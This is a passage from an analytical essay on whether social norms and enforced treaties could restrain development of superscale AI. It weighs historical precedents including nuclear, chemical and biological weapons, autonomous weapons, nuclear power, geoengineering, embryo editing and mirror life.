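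A newer treaty, which came into force in 2021, bans nuclear weapons outright. Its supporters hoped to stigmatise the weapons, as campaigners had done with landmines, even if the countries that owned them refused to sign. By October 2025 it had 74 members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), but none of the nine nuclear states has joined.

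### The nuclear taboo and deterrence

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that the usual explanation, deterrence through fear of retaliation, is not enough. It can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other, but the United States also did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or Iraq, which had none. She thinks American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable, partly because of public feeling and the antinuclear movement.

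Some of her best evidence comes from officials who resented the taboo. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Their wish to destroy it suggests that it limited what they could do.

Sceptics reply that a country without nuclear weapons may have a nuclear-armed ally, and that the weapons were often of little military use. Scientists who studied their possible use in Vietnam for the Pentagon in 1966 gave military reasons against it that would have deterred even a general with no moral objections. They concluded that nuclear weapons would achieve little against forces scattered in the jungle, and warned that large American bases would make much better targets if the Soviet Union gave its allies nuclear weapons in return.

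The taboo also seems weaker among the public than Tannenwald's account suggests. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how they would destroy an imaginary al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. About a fifth preferred nuclear missiles when these were as likely to succeed as conventional ones, and about half did when the nuclear missiles were twice as likely to succeed. Presidents and officers may feel the taboo more strongly than survey respondents, but the result fits the idea behind premise 2, that disapproval restrains people until the gain is large enough.

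The taboo restrained the use of nuclear weapons but not their development. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 31,000 in 1967, the period when Tannenwald thinks the taboo took hold. A similar norm against superscale AI could leave every laboratory free to keep developing it.

### Chemical weapons

States have gone further with chemical weapons, and nearly all have now promised not to possess them. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), traces the norm to the Hague conference of 1899, where governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas before anyone had made an effective one. People also condemned submarines and bombers when they were new, but got used to them. Price thinks gas remained stigmatized partly because the ban came first. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a norm against a technology that does not exist yet.

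The ban failed in the First World War. At Ypres in April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders, which let it argue that it had not used projectiles, and soon both sides were firing gas shells. In the Second World War the main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. Deterrence is an obvious explanation. Hitler, whose government murdered millions of people with gas, was not sparing soldiers on moral grounds. Germany held back its new nerve agents partly because its experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. Italy and Japan used gas in Ethiopia and China, where their victims could not retaliate with gas.

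Price accepts that deterrence mattered, but argues that it worked as well as it did because many officers disliked gas and had neglected it between the wars, so no army was ready to use it on a large scale in 1939. He also points to the Pacific in 1945, when the United States could have used gas with little fear of Japanese retaliation but did not.

A third explanation is that gas is not very useful. It killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, around 1% of the military dead. In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that fast-moving modern armies with protective suits gain less from gas than from the same weight of explosives. Less capable armies in static wars can still benefit, which fits Iraq's use of gas against Iran in the 1980s and Syria's use of it in its civil war.

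Gas was easy to give up because it had low military value, but that does not explain why states agreed to destroy their old stocks under international supervision when they could have let them rust. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 only after a sarin attack near Damascus had led the United States to threaten air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. So the norm helped to get rid of a weapon that most armies could do without, but it was only partly effective where a government still wanted the weapon, even with inspectors and the threat of force behind it.

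### Biological weapons without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest thing to a test of whether norms alone can control a weapon. Its members promise not to develop biological weapons at all, which is the kind of promise opponents of superscale AI need, and no international inspectors check whether they comply. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, a decision Joy took as his precedent, and it destroyed its stocks.

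The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded soon afterwards that officially made vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the weapons at the programme's peak. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected in 1989.

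Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that many of the people involved in the program believed the United States was secretly cheating too. It was not, but nobody could show them that. This is relevant to AI because a side in an assurance game may build in the mistaken belief that the other is building. A norm cannot correct that mistake if neither side can see whether the other is following it.

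The convention had some effect. No government now defends biological weapons in public, and a state that has to hide them cannot easily use them to threaten anyone. Secrecy would limit an AI programme much less, because a government could use a superhuman system to plan, design weapons or break into networks without admitting that the system existed.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that the great powers accepted a ban on biological weapons that nobody could check because violations did not threaten them very much. Biological weapons might infect the attacker's own side, and states with nuclear weapons already had something better. British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a megaton bomb. The ban also suited the great powers because it removed a cheap weapon that poorer states might have wanted. A government that expected superscale AI to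 decide the balance of power would have more to fear from a rival's cheating.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", choose and attack targets without human intervention. The campaign against them is the closest test so far of a norm against military AI. Stop Killer Robots, now a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has called for binding rules since 2013, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Governments began discussing the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Members then set up a group of government experts, open to all of them, and have reconvened it every year since.

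Campaigners had some reason for hope, because in 1995 members of the same convention had banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had made regular use of them. But armies had plenty of other ways to stop a soldier, and they have shown far more interest in autonomous weapons than in blinding lasers. The convention also works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. The 2021 review conference agreed only to ten more days of expert talks in 2022, according to Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

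The campaign did much better in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records the first resolution on the subject, in 2023. A year later the Assembly adopted another by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024)). Later votes were 164 to 6 in December 2025, according to the United Nations, and 163 to 5 in October 2026, according to Excélsior.

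Support for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons stayed close to its maximum while the opposition became more powerful. In 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States and Israel voted against the 2025 and 2026 resolutions, and China abstained on both. The texts were also weak, which helped them attract votes. The campaign Stop Killer Robots was disappointed that the 2025 resolution only encouraged "further exchanges" and did not call for negotiations to begin (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

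In September 2026 the expert group finished three years of work on possible elements of an agreement. By then 76 states wanted to start negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. But Russia and the United States insisted on changes to the group's report. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to design, development, ethics and whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable. The remaining text still affirmed the need for human control, but it mostly covered how armies use the weapons, not whether anyone should build them.

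The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on killer robots by 2028. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members did not commit to binding rules, which the UN secretary-general had wanted them to start negotiating by the end of the year. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept.

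Several other governments relied on the loudest opponents to resist a binding agreement. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding one, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Guardian report. A month earlier, France had joined 50 countries in calling human control over the use of force urgent. China was open to a new protocol but has said it favours binding rules "when conditions have matured", which a French analyst calls calculated ambiguity.

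A vote at the United Nations in December 2025 is a starker example of the difference between accepting a norm and accepting a rule. The United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution demanding that humans stay in control of nuclear weapons, though all three had declared in 2022 that humans would stay in control of theirs.

Meanwhile the weapons are spreading. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes them as already a reality. Activists quoted by the Associated Press say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. After 13 years, the campaign has the support of a large majority of the world's governments but no binding rule, and the armies that matter most are still developing the weapons. This is strong evidence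 for premises 3 and 4 on military AI. Campaigners could leave the convention and write a treaty with willing governments, but the governments behind those armies would almost certainly stay out.

The result's implications for superscale AI are less clear. A cheap drone makes its owner stronger and poses little danger to the owner's capital, so the competition is close to a prisoner's dilemma. Many countries can make drones, and an ordinary drone may need only new software to become autonomous. Superscale AI would be expensive and have few makers, and it might destroy them along with everyone else. But governments that will not accept limits on drones may be even less willing to give up something they expect to decide wars.

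### Must there be a substitute?

Emery‑Xu and colleagues looked for treaties and norms going back to the middle of the nineteenth century, and found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If they are right, this is a problem for the wide reading as well as the narrow one, because the wide reading depends on a treaty that restricts such a technology.

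Apart from the ban on biological weapons, two treaties look like exceptions. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but not to develop them, and the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there by the time they signed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew when missile defence began to look workable.

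Maas's list of abandoned weapons includes radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive "death dust" over an enemy. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave them up, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. But a norm was probably not the main reason. The dust was difficult to make, store and deliver, much of it would have decayed before anyone used it, and all three countries had nuclear bombs.

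In 1954 the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it, and some of the government's scientific advisers were appalled. It was also a poor weapon. The area that a bomb's blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield $Y$, so dividing the same yield among $N$ smaller bombs increases the total area by a factor of

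$$\frac{N\,(Y/N)^{2/3}}{Y^{2/3}} = N^{1/3}.$$

Ten thousand one-megaton bombs would therefore devastate about 21 times as much land as Teller's single bomb, and an air force could choose where to drop each one. By the 1960s the United States had thousands of large bombs, so it lost almost nothing by giving up Teller's.

Other cases on the list show restraint that lasted only while circumstances favoured it. In 1964 the United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radioactivity along its path, but by then ballistic missiles could already do the job. Russia announced in October 2025 that it had flown a nuclear-powered cruise missile. American plans for interceptors in orbit lapsed in the 1990s, and Trump revived the idea in 2025. Restraint on weather control has held up better. After the press revealed that American aircraft had been seeding clouds over Vietnam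 to flood supply routes, governments banned hostile changes to the environment in 1977. But nobody could prove that the seeding had achieved much, and the ban does not cover research.

The neutron bomb, which is not among Maas's examples, is perhaps a better case for norms. It kills mainly by radiation and does less damage to buildings, and many Europeans protested against it as a weapon that spared property and killed people. President Carter postponed its production in 1978, at least partly because of that opposition, but his successor, Ronald Reagan, ordered production in 1981. Even in this case, armies had other nuclear weapons for the same purpose.

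None of these cases refutes the no-substitute claim, but the claim has weaknesses. Armies that give up one weapon buy another, so one can nearly always find a substitute afterwards, and a weapon that nobody built can't be shown to have been powerful. Maas warns of a similar bias in explanations of past restraint. There are also very few technologies that were both clearly powerful and clearly irreplaceable. If there have been only three, and the great powers developed all of them, someone who started with no idea how likely restraint was should put the chance of it next time at one in five, by the usual rule of $1/(n+2)$ for $n$ failures and no successes. With ten such technologies, the chance would be one in twelve, which is low but far from zero.

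Emery‑Xu and his co-authors also overstate the case when they write that great powers have not accepted inspections as invasive as those for smaller states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit plants in the United States, Russia and China. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors lived for years outside each other's missile factories. Great powers will accept foreign inspections of weapons they can do without, so the value of a weapon may be a bigger obstacle to controlling it than the inspections are.

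Whether a government would accept a substitute for superscale AI depends on whether it expects to control the technology. A government that expects to control it will not settle for Tegmark's "tool AI", because it will want an advantage over rivals who also have tool AI. A government that expects to lose control has reason to treat superscale AI like plague germs, which armies distrusted because they might infect their own side. A government could be persuaded that it would lose control, and it would then have a selfish reason to give up superscale AI. Oppenheimer's committee could not make this argument in 1949. It could tell Truman that the hydrogen bomb was immoral and perhaps unnecessary, but not that it might act on its own against the United States.

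## What the history of civilian technologies shows

Oppenheimer's committee asked Truman to give up the hydrogen bomb, which he thought his country needed for its safety. A company that gives up a product, or a scientist who gives up an experiment that could make them famous, usually loses less, so norms should have a better chance against civilian technologies. Superscale AI has features of both military and civilian technologies. Governments may want it for power, but companies are building it, and they also want money and scientific credit.

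The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, collects cases in which people passed up such rewards. A case counts if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen on them directly. This is a harder test of restraint than superscale AI would pose, because the people who built the AI would be among the victims of a catastrophe. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger completed studies of three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

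### Nuclear power

*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger's nuclear study for AI Impacts, considers what would have happened if the United States had switched a fifth of its electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power. Under better regulation, nuclear power might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power kills far fewer than one, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save hardly any money and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

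American opponents achieved this restraint without winning a national ban. Protesters stopped a planned plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in 1964, and local groups grew into a national movement. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes after construction had started. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. Heninger is not sure whether activists intended these delays and higher costs or whether regulators had little reason to care if anyone built a plant. Slower growth in electricity demand after the 1973 oil crisis also discouraged construction, as did high interest rates, which made large projects expensive.

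Some European countries used the law more directly. Austria finished a plant at Zwentendorf, but in a 1978 referendum 50.5% voted against switching it on, and it never ran. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. Germany's anti-nuclear movement began with opposition to a single plant, at Wyhl, and gave rise to a Green Party that later entered government. Four days after a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors shut, and her government soon decided to close the rest. AI Impacts cites a paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who found that closing about half of Germany's reactors raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

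In all three countries public opinion defeated an established technology, but it did so through binding law, as the wide reading requires, and only within their own borders. France responded to the oil crisis with a huge programme of reactor building, which its government announced without public or parliamentary debate, and it now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. China stopped approving new plants after Fukushima but resumed in 2012, and now has about half of the world's reactors under construction. In 2024 the world's reactors generated more electricity than ever before.

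German campaigners could still count their own result as a success, because a reactor in China poses little danger to Germany. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Rick Korzekwa (2023), a colleague of Heninger's, explains why this reasoning may not carry over to AI. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. A norm against superscale AI could therefore be as effective as the norm against nuclear power and still not prevent that danger.

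Restraint has also weakened as countries want more electricity. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025, and Italy's government approved a draft law that would allow reactors again. AI companies are among the most eager new customers for nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, once its owner restarts it. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* opposes the nuclear revival and criticizes its supporters for using the AI race with China to justify abandoning safety limits that date from the Cold War.

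### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means changing the climate on a large scale to counteract global warming. The best-known method is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. No country has tried it, although Heninger's companion study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

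Scientists themselves did much to hold back research on solar geoengineering. For decades a taboo discouraged work on it, and until 2006 only one or two papers appeared each year. That year Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay in favour of research. His essay broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

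Opponents had more lasting success against outdoor geoengineering experiments. Most climate scientists disliked the idea, so public funders rarely paid for it, and environmental groups campaigned against individual tests. British researchers planned to spray water from a balloon a kilometre up, but postponed the test in 2011 and later cancelled it. A Harvard team gave up a balloon flight in northern Sweden in 2021 after representatives of the indigenous Saami people objected. In California, a city council shut down a machine that sprayed sea salt to reflect sunlight, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024). A few tests went ahead. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* counts two small releases of particles since 2008, in Russia and Britain.

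Stopping experiments also helps to stop deployment. Large countries seem unwilling to alter the climate without evidence that it is safe, and scientists cannot gather much of that evidence without experiments. This may be the best civilian example for the narrow reading, because the restraint came mostly from disapproval and very little from binding law. But that restraint depended on acting early. Korzekwa doubts that a research community could make AI taboo now that so many people have built careers on it.

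The temptation may also be weaker than it seems, because the trillions of dollars in benefits would be spread across the world. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the total. An oil company would gain little or nothing. In the stylised example of the race to build AI, $G$ is the actor's own gain, so a technology worth trillions to humanity can still have a small $G$ for everyone who could deploy it. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. He expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create, since they can charge for it.

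As the world warms, the temptation to use solar geoengineering is growing and the norm against it is weakening. A startup called Make Sunsets has released 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for them, although the amounts are too small to affect the climate. Mexico responded by banning such releases. Another startup, Stardust Solutions, has raised $60 million and planned its first outdoor tests for as early as April 2026, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). A moratorium under the UN biodiversity convention discourages large-scale use but does not explicitly prohibit small commercial experiments. In October more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik that Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes as a hesitant debut for the field.

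Governments may come to want geoengineering for more than its effect on the climate. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue it for strategic advantage. Probably only a few actors could build it, since research reported in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) suggests that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. That should make restraint easier, but it also makes the norm against geoengineering depend on a few powerful governments.

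Some American states have begun to replace the norm with law, partly for bad reasons. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned geoengineering, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* attributes the bans to a false belief that aircraft are already spraying the public with chemicals. In the latest legislative session, politicians in 29 states introduced 70 bills to restrict geoengineering or weather modification. Only one passed, even though popular suspicion of the technology is strong and it has hardly any industry behind it.

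### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. The trial can take two months and needs far fewer people than an ordinary one, in which researchers wait for volunteers to catch the disease by chance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in such trials. The first one began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

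AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that faster use of challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. If the pandemic's cost to the United States is spread evenly over 25 months, two months account for $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American lives. Comparing deaths in the years before and after the vaccines arrived gives a lower estimate of about 20,000 lives. A separate study, cited in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimates that the trials could have saved one to eight months and between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. All these estimates assume that people could also have received the vaccines sooner, which would have required factories to produce them sooner.

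The objection to challenge trials comes from a history of abuse. German and Japanese doctors deliberately infected prisoners during the Second World War, and from the 1950s to the 1970s American researchers gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School in New York. Public anger over cases like these led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974, which set up ethics boards to review medical research. These boards are cautious even when delay does great harm, because they can expect blame if they approve a trial that kills someone, while hardly anyone notices if they block one that would have saved lives.

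It is unclear whether the drug companies were strongly tempted to do otherwise. Heninger thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars more by selling a vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand was not changing quickly and the companies might have sold the same doses anyway. This is also a case of delay rather than prevention, since ethics boards have approved challenge trials for dozens of diseases.

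The practice of leaving the decision to people who don't share in the reward may carry over to AI. Korzekwa suggests considering similar boards for AI safety, whose members would gain little from a successful product and would be blamed for a disaster. Medical boards can resist pressure because the law requires researchers to get their approval. A board that a company sets up for itself is much weaker. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a formal duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed Altman as chief executive. It reinstated him within five days, after almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave. The board had not accused him of endangering anyone, but a board that cannot dismiss a chief executive would also struggle to cancel the company's main product.

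### Genetic engineering, from Asilomar to edited embryos

The usual example of voluntary restraint is the 1974 moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In July of that year Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments, because they feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of funding in 1976, and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

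The Asilomar meeting made the research safer but did not end it, and was never meant to. Biologists paused their work for only seven months and expected to resume it. They also paused before there was a biotechnology industry. Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, opened in 1976 and had bacteria making human insulin two years later. A moratorium still in force by then would have had to withstand pressure from investors and patients as well as curious scientists.

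AI researchers deliberately followed this example. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar and published 23 principles, one of which is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis and Musk both endorsed the principles. Leading competitors had thus accepted a norm against reckless racing, but they still raced each other when competition intensified several years later.

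The norm against editing human embryos to make children is much stronger. Such edits pass to later generations, along with any mistakes. An international summit of scientists declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the method was safe and had broad public support. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, and none expressly allowed it.

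In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, but none warned the public. Although the norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos was almost universal, nobody was responsible for watching for breaches.

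For years afterwards no other scientist announced such a birth, so the outrage and the prison sentence may have deterred imitators. That is a fairly good outcome for embryo editing, where one breach affected three children and their descendants, but it would not be good enough for superscale AI if the first system could cause a catastrophe.

Companies are now testing the norm more openly. In 2025 two American startups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said they were working on embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was among its backers. The company says it wants to establish whether the method is safe before anyone uses it. The main obstacle in the United States is legal. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited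 embryo, and it has to renew the ban every year. Most families lose little from the ban, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose one without the disease.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is the case most like superscale AI, because scientists are trying to prevent something that does not exist yet and that might threaten everyone. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria might fail against it, so it could infect people, animals and crops and spread unchecked.

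Scientists first warned against creating mirror organisms in 1992, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes others who hoped to build a separate industrial biology from these organisms, and who expected them to be safe because they would not interact with ordinary life. The European Union, the United States and China all funded projects, some as recently as 2019.

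In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless there was compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. JCVI, an American genetics institute, notes that several of the group had hoped to create such bacteria one day. Ireland reported in July 2026 that no research group was known to be working on a mirror organism.

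These scientists gave up a goal because an argument changed their minds about what they would be making. No law forbade it, and nobody threatened them. Premise 2 could fail for AI in the same way.

But mirror life has not yet been a hard test of restraint. Nobody can build it today, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, expects it to become possible in ten to 30 years. It would also bring hardly any benefit beyond the scientific achievement itself, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The commercial value is in mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones, and chemists can go on making those. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one mirror-image amino acid.

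Many people campaigning against mirror life do not trust self-restraint to last. Some of them write in Think Global Health that self-restraint is "not enough" and must become durable policy. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND report warning that some scientists may create it anyway because they reject the concerns or believe they can control the risks. RAND wants the United States to work with China before anyone makes the first mirror organism, because containing it afterwards might be impossible.

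Official action has been quick but incomplete. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. According to the policy, stopping everyone in the country from doing such research would take further legislation. No binding global prohibition exists, and many existing restrictions do not cover privately funded work.

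Two of the remaining difficulties also affect AI. Scientists disagree about how early in the development of a mirror bacterium a ban should begin, because the same methods lead to useful medicines. Sanders and Casar face the same problem with their list of "precursor" traits. The danger is also hard to prove in advance. Notes from an expert meeting that the British government convened in January 2025 recorded that many of the risks would remain unclear unless somebody created mirror life, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. A sceptic can therefore keep asking for evidence that nobody could safely produce.

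Mirror bacteria may also be closer than they seemed in 2024. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations, though it was not a mirror cell. Amodei has argued that sufficiently powerful AI could greatly speed up efforts to create a mirror bacterium.

### Technologies that left no trace

Half a dozen cases cannot show how often restraint works, and a longer list would depend on what historians happened to notice. Maas argues that historians undercount restraint, because a project that never got beyond a proposal may survive only as a footnote or in a secret file. When historians find an abandoned project, they may assume that it would never have worked and that its sponsors would have raced to build it if they had thought it would. Maas thinks this explanation is sometimes right, but that it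 hides cases where people were worried about risk, their reputation or public opinion.

The opposite worry is that lists of restraint include many technologies that were never viable or profitable, or that people dropped for reasons unrelated to danger. Maas's own list includes some such cases. The Soviet Union abandoned OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, and conflicts of interest among French officials helped end work on the hovertrain. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists further candidates that the group has not investigated, including airships, which would probably have lost their passengers to aeroplanes even if nobody had thought them dangerous.

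Two of Maas's examples are from AI. Neural networks, the basis of today's models, may have arrived decades late because early money and attention went to a rival approach. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and put the money into more practical computing. Neither delay came from fear of AI, and neither lasted once the methods worked and made money. People who drop a technology because its results are disappointing may return to it as soon as the results improve.

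The two biases distort the apparent rate of restraint in opposite directions. Suppose that people could have built 100 dangerous and tempting technologies and held back from 20. If historians know about all 80 that people built but only half of the other 20, they will find restraint in 10 cases out of 90, or 11%. If they also count 15 technologies that were never viable, the figure rises to 25 out of 105, or 24%. Nobody knows the real size of either error, so a count of past cases is weak evidence about the odds for AI.

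Individual cases are more informative when the technology clearly worked. German and Italian reactors were already producing electricity, and He Jiankui showed that embryo editing could produce living children. Norms mattered a great deal in both cases, but legislation closed the reactors and a court imprisoned He. The international ban on ozone-destroying CFCs also depended on law, and on substitutes. These cases support premise 5 against the narrow reading, but not against the wide one.

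### Whether AI meets the conditions for restraint

The American supersonic airliner had all three features that Maas links to restraint. It could not earn anything until it was finished, the federal government was paying for most of its development, and many people dreaded the sonic booms. In March 1971 Congress ended the funding, and Boeing never completed the aircraft. But Britain and France jointly built a supersonic airliner, and the Soviet Union built its own.

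| Condition | How it helps | Does AI meet it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way | Sponsors can stop before customers and investors depend on the technology | No. Companies sell each generation of models and use the income to build the next |
| A single institution in control | One decision can end the project | No. About ten companies in three countries might be capable, although only a handful of firms make the chips they need |
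| Public aversion | Politicians and companies pay a price for going ahead | Partly. About half the public in several Western countries prefers a pause, but few voters had made AI a priority by the middle of the year |

Public aversion has grown much stronger since Maas wrote in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first condition has become harder to meet, because AI now earns far more money than it did then. The second could change if governments took over AI development or if most of the companies failed, but a government that owned the only project might be even more eager to finish it.

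German nuclear power met neither of the first two conditions. Four companies owned most of the reactors and were making money from them, but public aversion still prevailed. This took 36 years, from the occupation of the building site at Wyhl to the 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power, and two nuclear disasters happened abroad in that time. The decision applied only to Germany.

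## What enforcement adds, and what it needs from public support

Public aversion closed Germany's reactors only by leading to a law. On the wide reading, a norm against superscale AI would also work by leading to rules that somebody enforces. A norm alone has three gaps that enforcement might close. It does not bind actors who reject it (coverage), what they gain by building may outweigh the disapproval (incentive), and they may build without anyone noticing (detection).

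The stylised example of the race shows how much a penalty could add. Suppose a law imposes a penalty $F$ on builders, and inspectors catch a builder with probability $d$. The actor now abstains when

$$S + dF + p(1-q)L > G.$$

As before, let the gain $G$ be 100 and the social sanction $S$ be 10. If a rival is certain to build, holding back does nothing to avert the catastrophe, so the expected penalty $dF$ has to exceed 90. If inspectors catch half of all builders, the penalty must exceed 180, and if they catch nine in ten, it must exceed 100. Either penalty would stop an actor that thinks the danger is imaginary. Inspections also help actors that are already worried. An actor that puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% needs no penalty if inspections give it reason to believe that the chance of a rival building is below 40%.

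### A treaty with inspectors

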